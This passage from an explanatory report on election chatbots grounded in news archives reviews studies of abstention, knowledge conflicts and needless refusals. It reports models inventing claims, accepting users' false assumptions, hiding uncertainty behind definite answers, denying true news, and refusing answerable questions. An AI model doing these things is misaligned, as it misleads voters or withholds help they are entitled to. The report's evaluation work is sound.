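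The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the models take a position even when the articles do not contain the answer. An answer that admits the gap and then states a firm position passes one of the three checks, and one that hedges the position passes two. If Claude always admitted the gap, its score of 83% would mean that it still took a position in between a quarter and a half of its answers. On the same assumption, Qwen would have done so in about 40% to just under 80%.

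Claude's fallback answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time, and Qwen's 79%. Guessing randomly between "agree" and "disagree" would match at most half, so both models had clearly learned something about the parties. Peters and colleagues think this is probably because the models' knowledge cutoffs are close to the elections. The published Wahl-O-Mat answers may even have been in their training data. A model answering questions about a mayoral candidate in Norvale would have neither advantage.

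None of these fallbacks broke an instruction. The system prompt told the models to use the context and added, "If you cannot find the answer in the provided context, say so." Claude and Qwen did so. Peters and colleagues deliberately let the models use their training knowledge, as general chatbots do, so the test can't show how often a model would use it when an operator had forbidden it. But Evrópuvefur's prompt has nearly the same clause about missing information, and an operator who relies on that clause alone should expect some models to report that the answer is missing and then answer anyway.

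Qwen also answered from memory, without a source, more often for some parties than for others. When the articles did not contain the answer, it scored 28 points lower on questions about Die Linke, a left-wing German party, than on those about the other parties, mainly because it fell back on memory more often. The pattern was similar for the Dutch parties SP and PVV.

The Dutch scores were higher overall, but the models and conditions ranked in the same order. Peters and colleagues used one prompt, ran most tests only once, and did not have people check the judges' verdicts. Small differences between the models are therefore weak evidence, but GPT-5.4's consistent abstention is hard to attribute to chance.

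### Why partial evidence can be harder than none

GPT-5.4 scored perfectly when given no evidence, but its scores varied more across the altered conditions than those of the other two models. The lack of an answer is obvious when a model is told there are no documents, but not when it receives a passage about the right party and subject.

One original passage said that the CDU/CSU, Germany's centre-right alliance, supports military aid to Ukraine. The vague version called peace in Europe a priority of the highest strategic importance that demands determined action, but didn't say whether the party backs the aid. If a model given the vague version answers "The CDU/CSU supports it", it is right about the party's position, but the passage doesn't support the answer.

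When the passages were vague, the models very rarely used outside knowledge openly. Instead, they read a position into the text. Only 61% of the answers told the reader that the evidence was unclear, and 24% added claims that the passage didn't contain. This misreading is harder to catch than the fallback in the previous test because the answer cites a real passage on the right subject.

When passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in the first passage and didn't mention the conflict. In the German test, the first passage usually gave the party's real position, so the models may have been following the passage order or their own knowledge. The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch test. Claude tended to mention both positions without covering either fully. If two Norvale articles disagreed about whether Holm supports the fare freeze,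 the chatbot should report both positions and the date of each article.

Older research had already found that adding documents can discourage abstention. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it has enough information for a plausible, definitive answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

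In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is welcome, since the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models still often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. The researchers suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

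The models also gave correct answers to 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. Others came from the model's training, or partly from training and partly from the documents. A tester who checks only whether answers are true will count all of them as successes, even though the documents did not fully support them.

These models date from 2024. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, found the same problem in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They told each model to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions whose evidence was insufficient. Chen and colleagues distinguish three difficulties, which are easy to find in Norvale:

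| Difficulty | Question | What the articles contain |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer is missing | How do Reyes and Holm differ on fares? | Reyes's promise, but nothing about Holm's position |
| The articles are on the subject but don't answer | How many people take the bus? | Two articles about bus fares, without passenger numbers |
| The answer is spread over several articles | Does the candidate who led the poll want to freeze fares? | The poll in article C and the promise in article A |

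The last question does have an answer, but a checker that reads each article separately would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

The articles may also give the wrong level of detail. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced one of six flaws into the question or the documents. Models recognised plainly missing information most easily. They had the most trouble with mismatches in detail, such as a question about a city's average income when the documents give only two people's salaries. In Norvale, a voter might ask who is ahead among people under 30. Article C reports only the city-wide poll, so "Reyes leads by five points" would look like an answer without being about that age group.

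Claude 4 Sonnet refused correctly in 73% of the flawed cases when given one document but in only 36% when given several. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several documents, at 47%. A refusal counted only if the model also named the right flaw. A voter would be content with a plain "the articles don't settle this", so these figures understate how often the models avoided a bad answer.

Three small models did much better in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026). When prompted to abstain if the retrieved passages didn't contain the answer, they answered at most 3% of such questions. This may be partly because software forced every response to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so the models had to choose explicitly. An operator could easily copy this, but it offers little protection against an article that is wrong. When a passage supported a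 false answer, the same models answered 42% of the time, because they were instructed to judge whether the context was sufficient, not whether it was true.

### Why models answer anyway

Training is part of the explanation. If developers train a model only on questions that the documents answer, the model gets no practice at abstaining and no penalty for an unsupported answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) addresses this by training models on several versions of each question: one with supporting evidence, one with conflicting evidence and one with none. The models learned to abstain when the search had failed to find the evidence, without measurably losing accuracy on questions that the evidence did support. It is not yet known whether the method can teach a model to judge partly relevant evidence.

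Training a model to reason at length before it answers can make it less likely to abstain when it lacks the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. The models did well on questions that nobody can answer but struggled when the context left out a necessary detail. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from.

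These models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Sometimes a model invented the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems without saying so in the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily. In their tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though they doubt it cures the underlying weakness.

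The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and developers may have since changed how they train reasoning models. An operator who can choose how long a model reasons should still test abstention at each setting, because more reasoning may improve the answers that the articles support but also produce more unsupported answers.

### Questions that assume something false

A voter can also ask a question that has no correct answer because it assumes something untrue. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, wrote 882 such questions from Wahl-O-Mat data. One was whether voters resented that the AfD, a far-right party, doesn't favour permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD does favour them, but a small Llama model replied that many voters had been angry.

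GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41% of its answers, rejected it in 38%, and was unclear in the rest. Lack of knowledge explains only some of these failures. The researchers also asked GPT-4o about each position directly six times. Even when it answered correctly all six times, it consistently rejected the false assumption in only 53% of cases. It also did better on direct questions when the correct answer was yes (90%) than when it was no (64%), which suggests a tendency to agree with the user.

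Models seem more likely to reject a false assumption when it is absurd. In a companion study, *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked about politicians who had supposedly given speeches or held language courses at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these false assumptions. The models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit also did well on leading questions, but those concerned well-known fraud stories. A plausible mistake about a party's position is probably still harder to catch.

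Unlike these models, a restricted chatbot has articles to check against, but they may not settle whether the voter's assumption is true. Suppose a voter asks, "Why does Holm oppose the fare freeze?" None of the three articles gives Holm's position. The chatbot shouldn't invent a reason. It also shouldn't reply that Holm supports the freeze, because missing coverage isn't evidence of support. It can say that the articles don't report Holm's position and then summarise what they do report about the freeze. An instruction that mentions only missing answers may not produce this reply, because the model may assume that Holm opposes the freeze and look only for the reason.

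### Needless refusals

A chatbot can also decline questions that its articles do answer. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the flawed cases, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Among the models that Muhamed and colleagues tested, those that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other (the correlation was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off).

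Other tests show the same problem. In tests by Chen and colleagues, one model refused 30% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer, and still answered more than half of those for which it lacked enough evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained every time the documents contradicted each other, but that Claude models also had the strongest tendency to abstain when they could have answered. These two results may well have the same cause.

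A needless refusal does harm even when it isn't counted as an error. A voter who hears that the articles contain nothing about Reyes's transport policy may conclude that Reyes has none. If the chatbot refuses questions about one candidate more often than about the other, its coverage is biased even if every answer it gives is accurate. Checking how often the information is really missing is particularly important for a system like Evrópuvefur's archive chatbot, which reported a lack of information in most of its answers.

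Many questions call for a partial answer. If a user asks how Reyes and Holm differ on fares, the Norvale chatbot can report Reyes's promise and add that the articles don't give Holm's position. If the prompt only allows the model to answer or decline, the model may leave out what the articles do say or invent what is missing.

Software can also check whether the evidence is sufficient before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built a small checker that assesses whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether they suffice when read together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of evidence for related examples, it ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. The checker takes about 0.04 seconds, so the reader wouldn't notice the delay.

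A checker that is wrong in one comparison out of six shouldn't be the only thing that determines whether the chatbot answers. Joren and colleagues combined a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient with the model's own estimate of whether it was right, and let the operator set the threshold for answering. In their tests, the share of correct answers among the questions answered rose by 2–10%. But part of that gain comes from letting the model answer from insufficient documents when it is likely to be right. An operator who wants only grounded answers would lose that part of the gain.

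### When is an answer from memory worth the risk?

Suppose the articles don't contain the answer, but the model might know it. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer and C the cost of a wrong one. If saying nothing is worth zero, the chatbot should answer when

p·B > (1 − p)·C

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected cost. Rearranged, the rule is p > C / (B + C).

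A voter asks for the deadline to register and for the name of the university that Holm attended. A right answer to either saves the voter a few minutes, so B is 1. A wrong deadline could cost the voter their vote, while a wrong university is a minor embarrassment. The costs of 50 and 2 below are only illustrations. The match rates from *Polistemics* serve as examples of p:

| | Registration deadline | Holm's university |
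|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a right answer (B) | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrong answer (C) | 50 | 2 |
| Probability needed | 50/51 = 98% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Benefit against cost at p = 93% | 0.93 against 3.50: decline | 0.93 against 0.14: answer |
| Benefit against cost at p = 79% | 0.79 against 10.50: decline | 0.79 against 0.42: answer |

Some other biographical questions are riskier. If the voter asks whether Holm has a criminal record, a false yes could damage Holm, mislead other voters and expose the publisher to a lawsuit. Any estimate of the harm from a wrong answer has to include harm to people outside the conversation.

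Declining is worth more than zero if the chatbot can refer the voter to a good source. If the voter can find Holm's university on the election office's candidate page, declining with a link might be worth 0.8. The chatbot should then answer only if p·B − (1 − p)·C is greater than 0.8, which raises the required probability from 67% to just over 93%. With a good referral available, the chatbot has little reason to answer even the harmless question from memory.

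A warning label, by contrast, lowers the required probability that the answer is correct. If the label led four out of five readers to check the deadline, the expected harm from a wrong one would fall from 50 to 10, and the required probability from 98% to 91%. But people may not read warnings that carefully.

The model might be able to apply the rule itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models in the prompt to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. This is the same rule with B set to 1. The proposal is meant for model tests, so that they stop rewarding guesses, but an operator could use similar wording.

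Models estimate p poorly. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, more than 73% of the replies gave the highest possible confidence, although only 40–69% were correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models usually stated lower confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, but their confidence in wrong answers was often still high. One DeepSeek model's average confidence was nearly the same for both.

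An operator can instead estimate p for each type of question by asking the model many questions without articles and checking the answers. This works for low thresholds, but high ones require many more questions. If a model answers n test questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the model is right about deadlines at least 98% of the time, the operator would need 150 correct answers in a row. Norvale doesn't have 150 deadlines, and a good record on other cities' deadlines might not predict the model's accuracy on Norvale's.

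### Strict silence or a labelled fallback?

Under strict silence, a chatbot declines to answer whenever its articles don't settle a question, though it may refer the user to another source. The main argument for this policy is that the publisher can vouch for every factual claim in an answer, or at least trace it to an article. Strict silence also makes the chatbot easier to test, because any claim that the articles don't support is a fault. With labelled fallback, a tester must check both whether the claim is true and whether the label is right.

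The label is a weak point because it depends on the model recognising that the articles lack the answer. In *Polistemics*, the models did this far more reliably when there was no evidence than when the evidence was vague, so labels would tend to be missing where readers need them most. A label can also be lost when someone shares a screenshot that leaves it out. Qwen's uneven treatment of parties is another reason for a political chatbot to decline to answer, because a label doesn't correct the imbalance of answering from memory more often about one party than another.

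One argument for labelled fallback is that a voter who gets no answer may ask a general chatbot next, and get an answer from the same kind of memory without the warning. If the restricted chatbot's model is right 93% of the time, as Claude was about German parties, refusing to answer withholds 93 correct answers for every seven wrong ones it prevents. Refusing can also look absurd, and a chatbot that won't explain what a mayor does because no article explains it will soon seem useless. A labelled reply is honest because it tells the voter what the articles don't cover and clearly marks the answer that comes from memory.

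The harm from a refusal depends largely on where the voter goes next. A voter who follows a link to the election office loses only a minute. One who turns to a general chatbot with web search may still get a better answer than the restricted chatbot could give from memory, at least for recent facts such as the election result. Falling back on memory is most useful to voters who would otherwise give up, but none of these studies measured how many voters give up after a refusal, or how many readers notice a label.

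The rule above suggests deciding by type of question. An election chatbot should decline questions about deadlines, results, polls and candidates' positions and refer users elsewhere, because wrong answers are harmful, the facts change quickly and an official source usually exists. A labelled answer is easier to defend for slow-changing background, such as how long a mayor's term lasts or what a transport authority does. It is better still for the operator to write a short background article on these subjects and add it to the set, as Aftonbladet did with its second database.

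## What happens when an article contradicts what the model learned in training?

Sometimes an article answers the question but contradicts the model's training data. In September 2026, Andy Burnham gave his first Labour conference speech as British prime minister, which Full Fact checked for accuracy in *Andy Burnham's first Labour Party conference speech as PM* (2026). A model whose training ended in 2025 learned from many texts that Keir Starmer was prime minister and Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester.

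Suppose a British newspaper runs a restricted chatbot on that model, and a reader asks who the prime minister is. The model answers Burnham if it follows the newspaper's articles, but if it follows its training it answers Starmer, which is wrong and unsupported by the articles. It could also mix the two and attribute a new policy to "Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester". An editor could easily miss that mistake, because the name and the policy both match the article.

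Political news constantly contradicts what models learned in training, because parties change position and parliaments amend laws. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

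As with Vietnam's redrawn map, a model trained after a change can still give the old answer, because its training data also contains years of older text. Augenstein calls this an intra-memory conflict, and calls a conflict between the training data and a supplied document a context-memory conflict. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on who held various offices. The models sometimes named the former holder even though the researchers could show that the models had learned the current one. Putting a date before the question fixed 61–81% of those cases. The researchers couldn't reliably predict which questions would get an outdated answer, so an operator would have to add the date to every question.

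### Strong beliefs and implausible articles

A model is more likely to keep its own answer when it assigns that answer a higher probability or when the document's answer is further from it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both effects with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, each paired with a text that contained the answer. Six models first answered without the text. The researchers then changed the answer in the text, sometimes slightly and sometimes wildly, and asked the models again with the text.

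When asked what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee in the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory. The correct answer is 1976. It answered 1965 when the supplied text gave that year, but still answered 1975 when the text gave 1899 or 2053.

For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, the share of answers that followed the text fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At the steepest rate, that share would be about 32 points lower at a probability of 90% than at 20% (0.45 × 70).

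Even so, the models often followed the text. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the text was wrong, it followed the text 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus. When the text was right and their own answers were wrong, the six models kept them in only 4–7% of cases.

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) counted agreement with a false text as a success. They generated about 1,000 texts that supported wrong answers to school science questions, for example that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. The prompt told the models to use "only the information provided in the context". GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a text, but when given one, it gave the false text's answer only 47.5% of the time. It was probably less likely to follow the false texts because it knew the science well and the claims were absurd.

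A sudden change of government resembles the science questions, because the model strongly favors the answer it learned in training and the news may look implausible. A new poll is very different, because the model learned little in training that could contradict it. The models in *ClashEval* answered only 6–11% of the questions about recent news correctly without a text, and 91–97% with the correct text. Trouble is therefore most likely with officeholders, long-held party positions and well-known laws, and less likely with the daily figures in political stories.

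These models are from 2024. In the more recent test by Peters and colleagues, swapping a party's position for an opponent's barely lowered the scores, but they warn against concluding from this that models are robust in general.

### When a model calls true news false

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly.

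The ChatGPT model's knowledge cutoff was September 2024, but when researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that it had probably failed earlier because it didn't search. As far as anyone can tell, ChatGPT had relied only on its training data the first time, and had not read an article about the capture and rejected it.

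If a restricted chatbot's search misses the article about an event that happened after the model's training, the reader's question is the only text in the context that mentions the event, and the model may try to correct the reader. The system prompt should tell the model that real events may have happened since its training. If the articles don't mention an event, the model should say so rather than deny that it happened.

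Some suspicion of breaking news is reasonable. AAP's *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* found that many viral images of the arrest were made with AI. A model that rejects sensational claims would correctly reject those pictures, but it would also deny that the arrest happened. That denial is worse than an ordinary outdated answer because, as CJR points out, it can persuade readers that someone has manipulated them.

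### When a model repeats an error it could have recognised

The opposite failure may be more common in current models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models by giving them documents that argued for a wrong answer. The test used 86 questions about health, psychology and economics that every model could answer reliably, plus two older sets of questions, including the one about school science.

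The models usually gave the document's answer, except on the science questions. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models mentioned it more often in their written reasoning than in their answers.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the false documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors, but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is a problem for newsrooms, where a claim about magnetic wood is less likely than a plausible error such as a miscopied figure or an old deadline.

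Luo and colleagues used no system prompt. Instructing the model to follow the documents probably makes the problem worse, judging by *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026). The paper collects 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. They include the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. The outdated documents were genuine and had been correct when written.

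Among questions that the models answered correctly without a document, an outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With an added instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Newer models are also vulnerable. A single outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a "compliance regime", in which the supplied text determines the answer even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Operators of restricted chatbots ask for this compliance. It keeps the model's outdated knowledge out of the answers, but it also prevents the model from using its correct knowledge to catch outdated articles.

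### Report the article or warn the reader?

In Norvale, article B says that the transport authority puts the cost of the fare freeze at 4 million a year. Suppose the model learned in training that the authority had estimated 6 million the year before. The reporter may have miscopied the figure, or the authority may have lowered its estimate. The model can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

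| Reply | If the reporter miscopied 6 million as 4 million | If the authority lowered its estimate to 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| "The freeze will cost 4 million a year." | Wrong figure, presented as fact | Current figure, but still only an estimate |
| "A 5 May article says the authority puts the cost at 4 million a year." | Wrong figure, but the reader can trace it | Correct |
| The same, plus "This may be wrong. I recall a figure of 6 million." | Useful warning | Needless doubt about a correct article |
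| "The authority puts the cost at 6 million a year." | Correct, but no article supports it | Outdated and ungrounded |

The case for the second reply, strict reporting with attribution, is that the model judges recent news poorly. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on claims from after its training. Newer models have later cutoffs, but every model eventually has to judge news from after its cutoff.

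False warnings would also outnumber justified ones, as with automatic grounding checks, because most articles are right. If 1% of answers were based on a faulty article, and the model flagged a quarter of those but also 2% of the rest, readers would see about eight false warnings for every justified one. The 2% is an assumption, but Luo and colleagues found that models occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct. Readers might soon learn to ignore the warnings. If most of the false warnings were on articles about one candidate, they would also be unfair.

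The case for warning readers is that attributing a false claim to an article doesn't prevent the harm. A voter who misses the registration deadline because "an article says" it is Friday still loses their vote, and many people will read only the date. It also seems wrong for a model to withhold good evidence that a deadline is false. In tests by Luo and colleagues, models that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. But the documents were always wrong, so the tests don't show that flags are equally trustworthy when the news is right and the model is out of date.

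On balance, a restricted chatbot should warn readers about problems it can show them in the articles, such as an article being two years old or another article giving a different figure. If an article conflicts only with what the model learned in training, the chatbot should refer the conflict to an editor. For deadlines and voting rules, it should always link to the election office as well.

Wu and colleagues tested a method that could help editors find errors. It compared the model's answers with and without the document and used the one to which the model assigned the higher probability. An adjusted version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%. But when the document was right, GPT-4o wrongly kept its own answer in 8.5% of cases, up from about 2%. In a restricted chatbot, switching to the model's own answer would mean answering from training without telling the user. An operator could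 instead keep the article-based answer and alert an editor whenever the model assigns a high probability to an answer that contradicts the article. Every real change of government would also trigger the alert, but an editor could dismiss it once for all later questions.

### What to do with a corrected article

In late 2026, Burnham told Parliament that the National Wealth Fund, a public investment body, had committed £1 billion to offshore wind off Scotland's east coast. The claim was wrong, and he later corrected the record, according to Full Fact's *Andy Burnham corrects parliamentary record over PMQs offshore wind claim* (2026).

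An article from the day of the speech may still accurately report what Burnham said. The sentence "Burnham told Parliament that the fund had committed £1 billion" is grounded and true. But even with that attribution, a reader who asks how much the fund has committed will get a false figure, so the chatbot also needs to report the correction.

Adding a second article about the correction may not be enough, because the search could return only the first one. It is safer to put a note in the original article, right beside the claim, so that both end up in the same chunk. If the newspaper made the error, it can replace the sentence. The operator then has to update the search index and delete any stored answers based on the old version. Other articles may have copied the error, so someone should search the archive for the same figure.

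Publishing a correction doesn't ensure that every chatbot will use it. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after its fact-checkers wrote about them. A newsroom has more control over its own chatbot because it can change the text the model receives.

### Dates, attribution and conflicting articles

Every article should carry its date, and the prompt should include today's. Otherwise a model may answer as if the present were close to the end of its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this by asking about recurring events. For example, naming PyeongChang, the 2018 host, as the most recent Winter Olympics host implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. Models trained to follow instructions declined to answer 54% of such questions. When they answered, the implied year tended to be near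 their training cutoff.

A model that is told the date of a question may still answer from an outdated text. Ahmed and colleagues gave models 50 old texts and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that each text still applied on one date but not on the other. This changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the text had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

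An operator should therefore add "This rule applied until 8 May 2026" to an old article rather than rely on "Published 3 March 2025". Someone has to know that the rule changed and find the articles that mention it. Doing this for an archive of 400,000 stories is impractical, but a newsroom could do it for officeholders, deadlines and voting rules. Ranking newer documents higher in search results helped less, reducing errors from outdated documents by 4.6–10 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

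A model that finished training before the campaign will have more outdated information about who holds office. An operator who still wants such a model should go by its release date rather than its stated cutoff, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that training data can run a few months past that cutoff.

Attributing claims in the answer lets readers see who made them and when, and attribution in the prompt may also help the model follow the article. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) presented a text as one speaker's account and asked what that speaker thought, instead of what was true. This made models more faithful to texts that contradicted what they had learned in training. An operator could likewise ask who the prime minister is according to the articles, instead of just who the prime minister is. The tests used models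 from 2023, so the gain may be smaller now.

When two articles disagree, "use the newer one" works for many questions but not all. An article from April may announce a law that starts in July, so in May the older article still describes the current rule. A recent column may mention a deadline carelessly, while last month's news report gives it correctly. If a candidate has changed position, the older article is part of the answer. A more careful rule could read:

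> If articles disagree about an office, a deadline or a rule, use the information that applies today and mention the change. If they report different positions from the same candidate, give both with their dates. If you cannot tell which article applies, say so and refer the voter to the election office.

Telling a model to flag conflicts between articles can make its other answers worse. Ming and colleagues told models to answer "conflict" when documents disagreed, then gave them ordinary documents with no disagreement. The instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. An operator who adds a rule for conflicting articles should also test it on questions where the articles agree, since voters probably ask mostly those.

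## Does restricting the sources make political answers more accurate?

A fair test gives the same model the same questions twice, once restricted to an article set and once not, and counts wrong answers and unanswered questions separately. Suppose someone tests the Norvale chatbot this way, asking about bus fares, the election winner and past turnout. Restricted to its articles, it answers the fares question correctly and declines the other two. With web search, it gets the fares and the winner right but gives a wrong turnout figure. In this example, restricting the sources prevents one wrong answer but also loses one correct answer.

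The questions also shouldn't come from the articles, or the restricted version's sources would always contain the answer. Ideally, the people judging the answers don't know which version produced them. No published test of a political chatbot seems to meet all of these conditions, but a few meet most of them.

### The Icelandic comparison

Evrópuvefur hadn't reopened to the public when Einarsson and colleagues ran their test, so they had no questions from real users. They took speeches, fact-checks and media reports from a nonprofit project that follows the referendum debate, grouped them by theme and had Gemini 3 Pro write questions from sample passages. The 287 questions covered the arguments in the debate, policy, history, common misconceptions, comparisons with other countries and the referendum itself.

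The software answered each question once from the archive and once with web search, mostly using a Gemini Pro model. From early May to the start of July 2026, five reviewers evaluated 449 of the 574 answers, for a total of 551 evaluations. They marked each answer on seven yes/no criteria, including whether it answered the question and whether it was factually accurate.

| Share of evaluations | Fixed archive | Web search |
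|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, among all evaluations | 71% | 81% |
| Accurate, among answers that addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among answers that addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

In the two accuracy rows, the archive version scored lower across all answers but four points higher among answers that addressed the question, because a reply that says the archive lacks the information tends to fail several criteria at once, including accuracy. The four-point lead isn't statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the data are consistent with the archive version being anywhere from three points worse to 11 points better. Reviewers also disagreed about accuracy on about a quarter of the answers that more than one of them had marked.

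Even the 89% and 85% come from different sets of questions. Reviewers marked both versions' answers to 179 questions. Web search answered 82 that the archive version didn't, and the archive version answered eight that web search didn't. That probably leaves about 80 questions that both answered. Comparing accuracy on those would be the fairest test, but Einarsson and colleagues don't report it separately.

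The reviewers could tell the versions apart, because one linked to Evrópuvefur articles and the other to outside websites. They may have trusted a university archive more than an unfamiliar website, or marked the archive down for being old. A co-author who supervised the reviewers works for the organisation that runs the service. The prompts also differed, and only the archive prompt told the model to say when it lacked information.

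Much of the gap in coverage comes from the archive's age, since it stops in 2013 and the questions came from the debate of 2026. The archive version failed to answer 59% of the time on positions in the current debate, but also 55% of the time on historical context. The archive lacks more than a decade of recent history, and its writers may never have covered some older subjects. The 48.5% is therefore specific to this archive, and an up-to-date one could do much better.

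The archive version included a disclaimer that the material was insufficient in 87% of the replies that failed to answer the question and in 70% of all its answers. Roughly half of the answers that reviewers accepted must therefore have had one too. Those were presumably partial answers, which are often the best that a restricted chatbot can give.

Only 19 evaluations found that web search had failed to answer. Twice the software returned the model's working notes or a record of its searches instead of a finished answer. Other failures began with a false assumption in the question, such as that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution.

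### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

Multiplying coverage by accuracy shows what each version would do with 100 questions. This is a calculation from the published rates, not a result that Einarsson and colleagues report:

| Per 100 questions | Fixed archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 48.5 × 0.89 = about 43 | 91.5 × 0.85 = about 78 |
| Inaccurate answers | 48.5 × 0.11 = about 5 | 91.5 × 0.15 = about 14 |
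| Unanswered | About 52 | About 8 |

The archive version makes roughly eight fewer errors, mostly because it answers fewer questions. At the web version's accuracy, 48.5 answers would include about seven errors, compared with the web version's 14. The further drop from seven to five reflects better accuracy, but the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant.

The table counts every unanswered question as free of errors, so it may undercount them. Judging by the published rates, reviewers failed a little under half of the archive version's non-answers on accuracy. Many of those replies probably failed only because they didn't answer the question, but some may have contained false statements, so the true figure is probably at least five.

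Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one cost C, and an unanswered question count as 0. With one more decimal place, the totals are:

archive = 43.2 − 5.3 × C

web search = 77.8 − 13.7 × C

Web search is better than the archive if a wrong answer does less than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. Above that ratio, the archive is better. Above about eight, even the archive does more harm than good, and it would be better for the chatbot not to answer. In the earlier example of a registration deadline, a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, so an operator shouldn't rely on either version for such questions without a separate check.

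Giving credit for good referrals also changes the result. If sending the reader to another source is worth 0.8 of a right answer, the archive version scores 84.4 and web search 84.6 before errors are penalized. With almost any penalty for errors, the archive version is ahead. But the 0.8 value was for a question about a candidate's university, which anyone can look up on an official page. An equally good referral would be hard to find for a question about how EU membership would affect Icelandic fishing.

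### The sources behind the web answers

Reviewers could also flag individual sources. They flagged at least one in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%) and in 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%).

These two figures are not comparable because reviewers judged the two sources under different rules. They could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but they could flag an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. Because reviewers couldn't flag an archive article as biased, the study can't show that the archive was less biased than the web.

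Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers most often objected that a page was partisan or an opinion piece, or that the answer should have cited the original source. One wrote about Wikipedia that "everyone and their grandmother can write on it". Some complaints were practical, such as broken links and paywalls. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, so most flags are one person's opinion.

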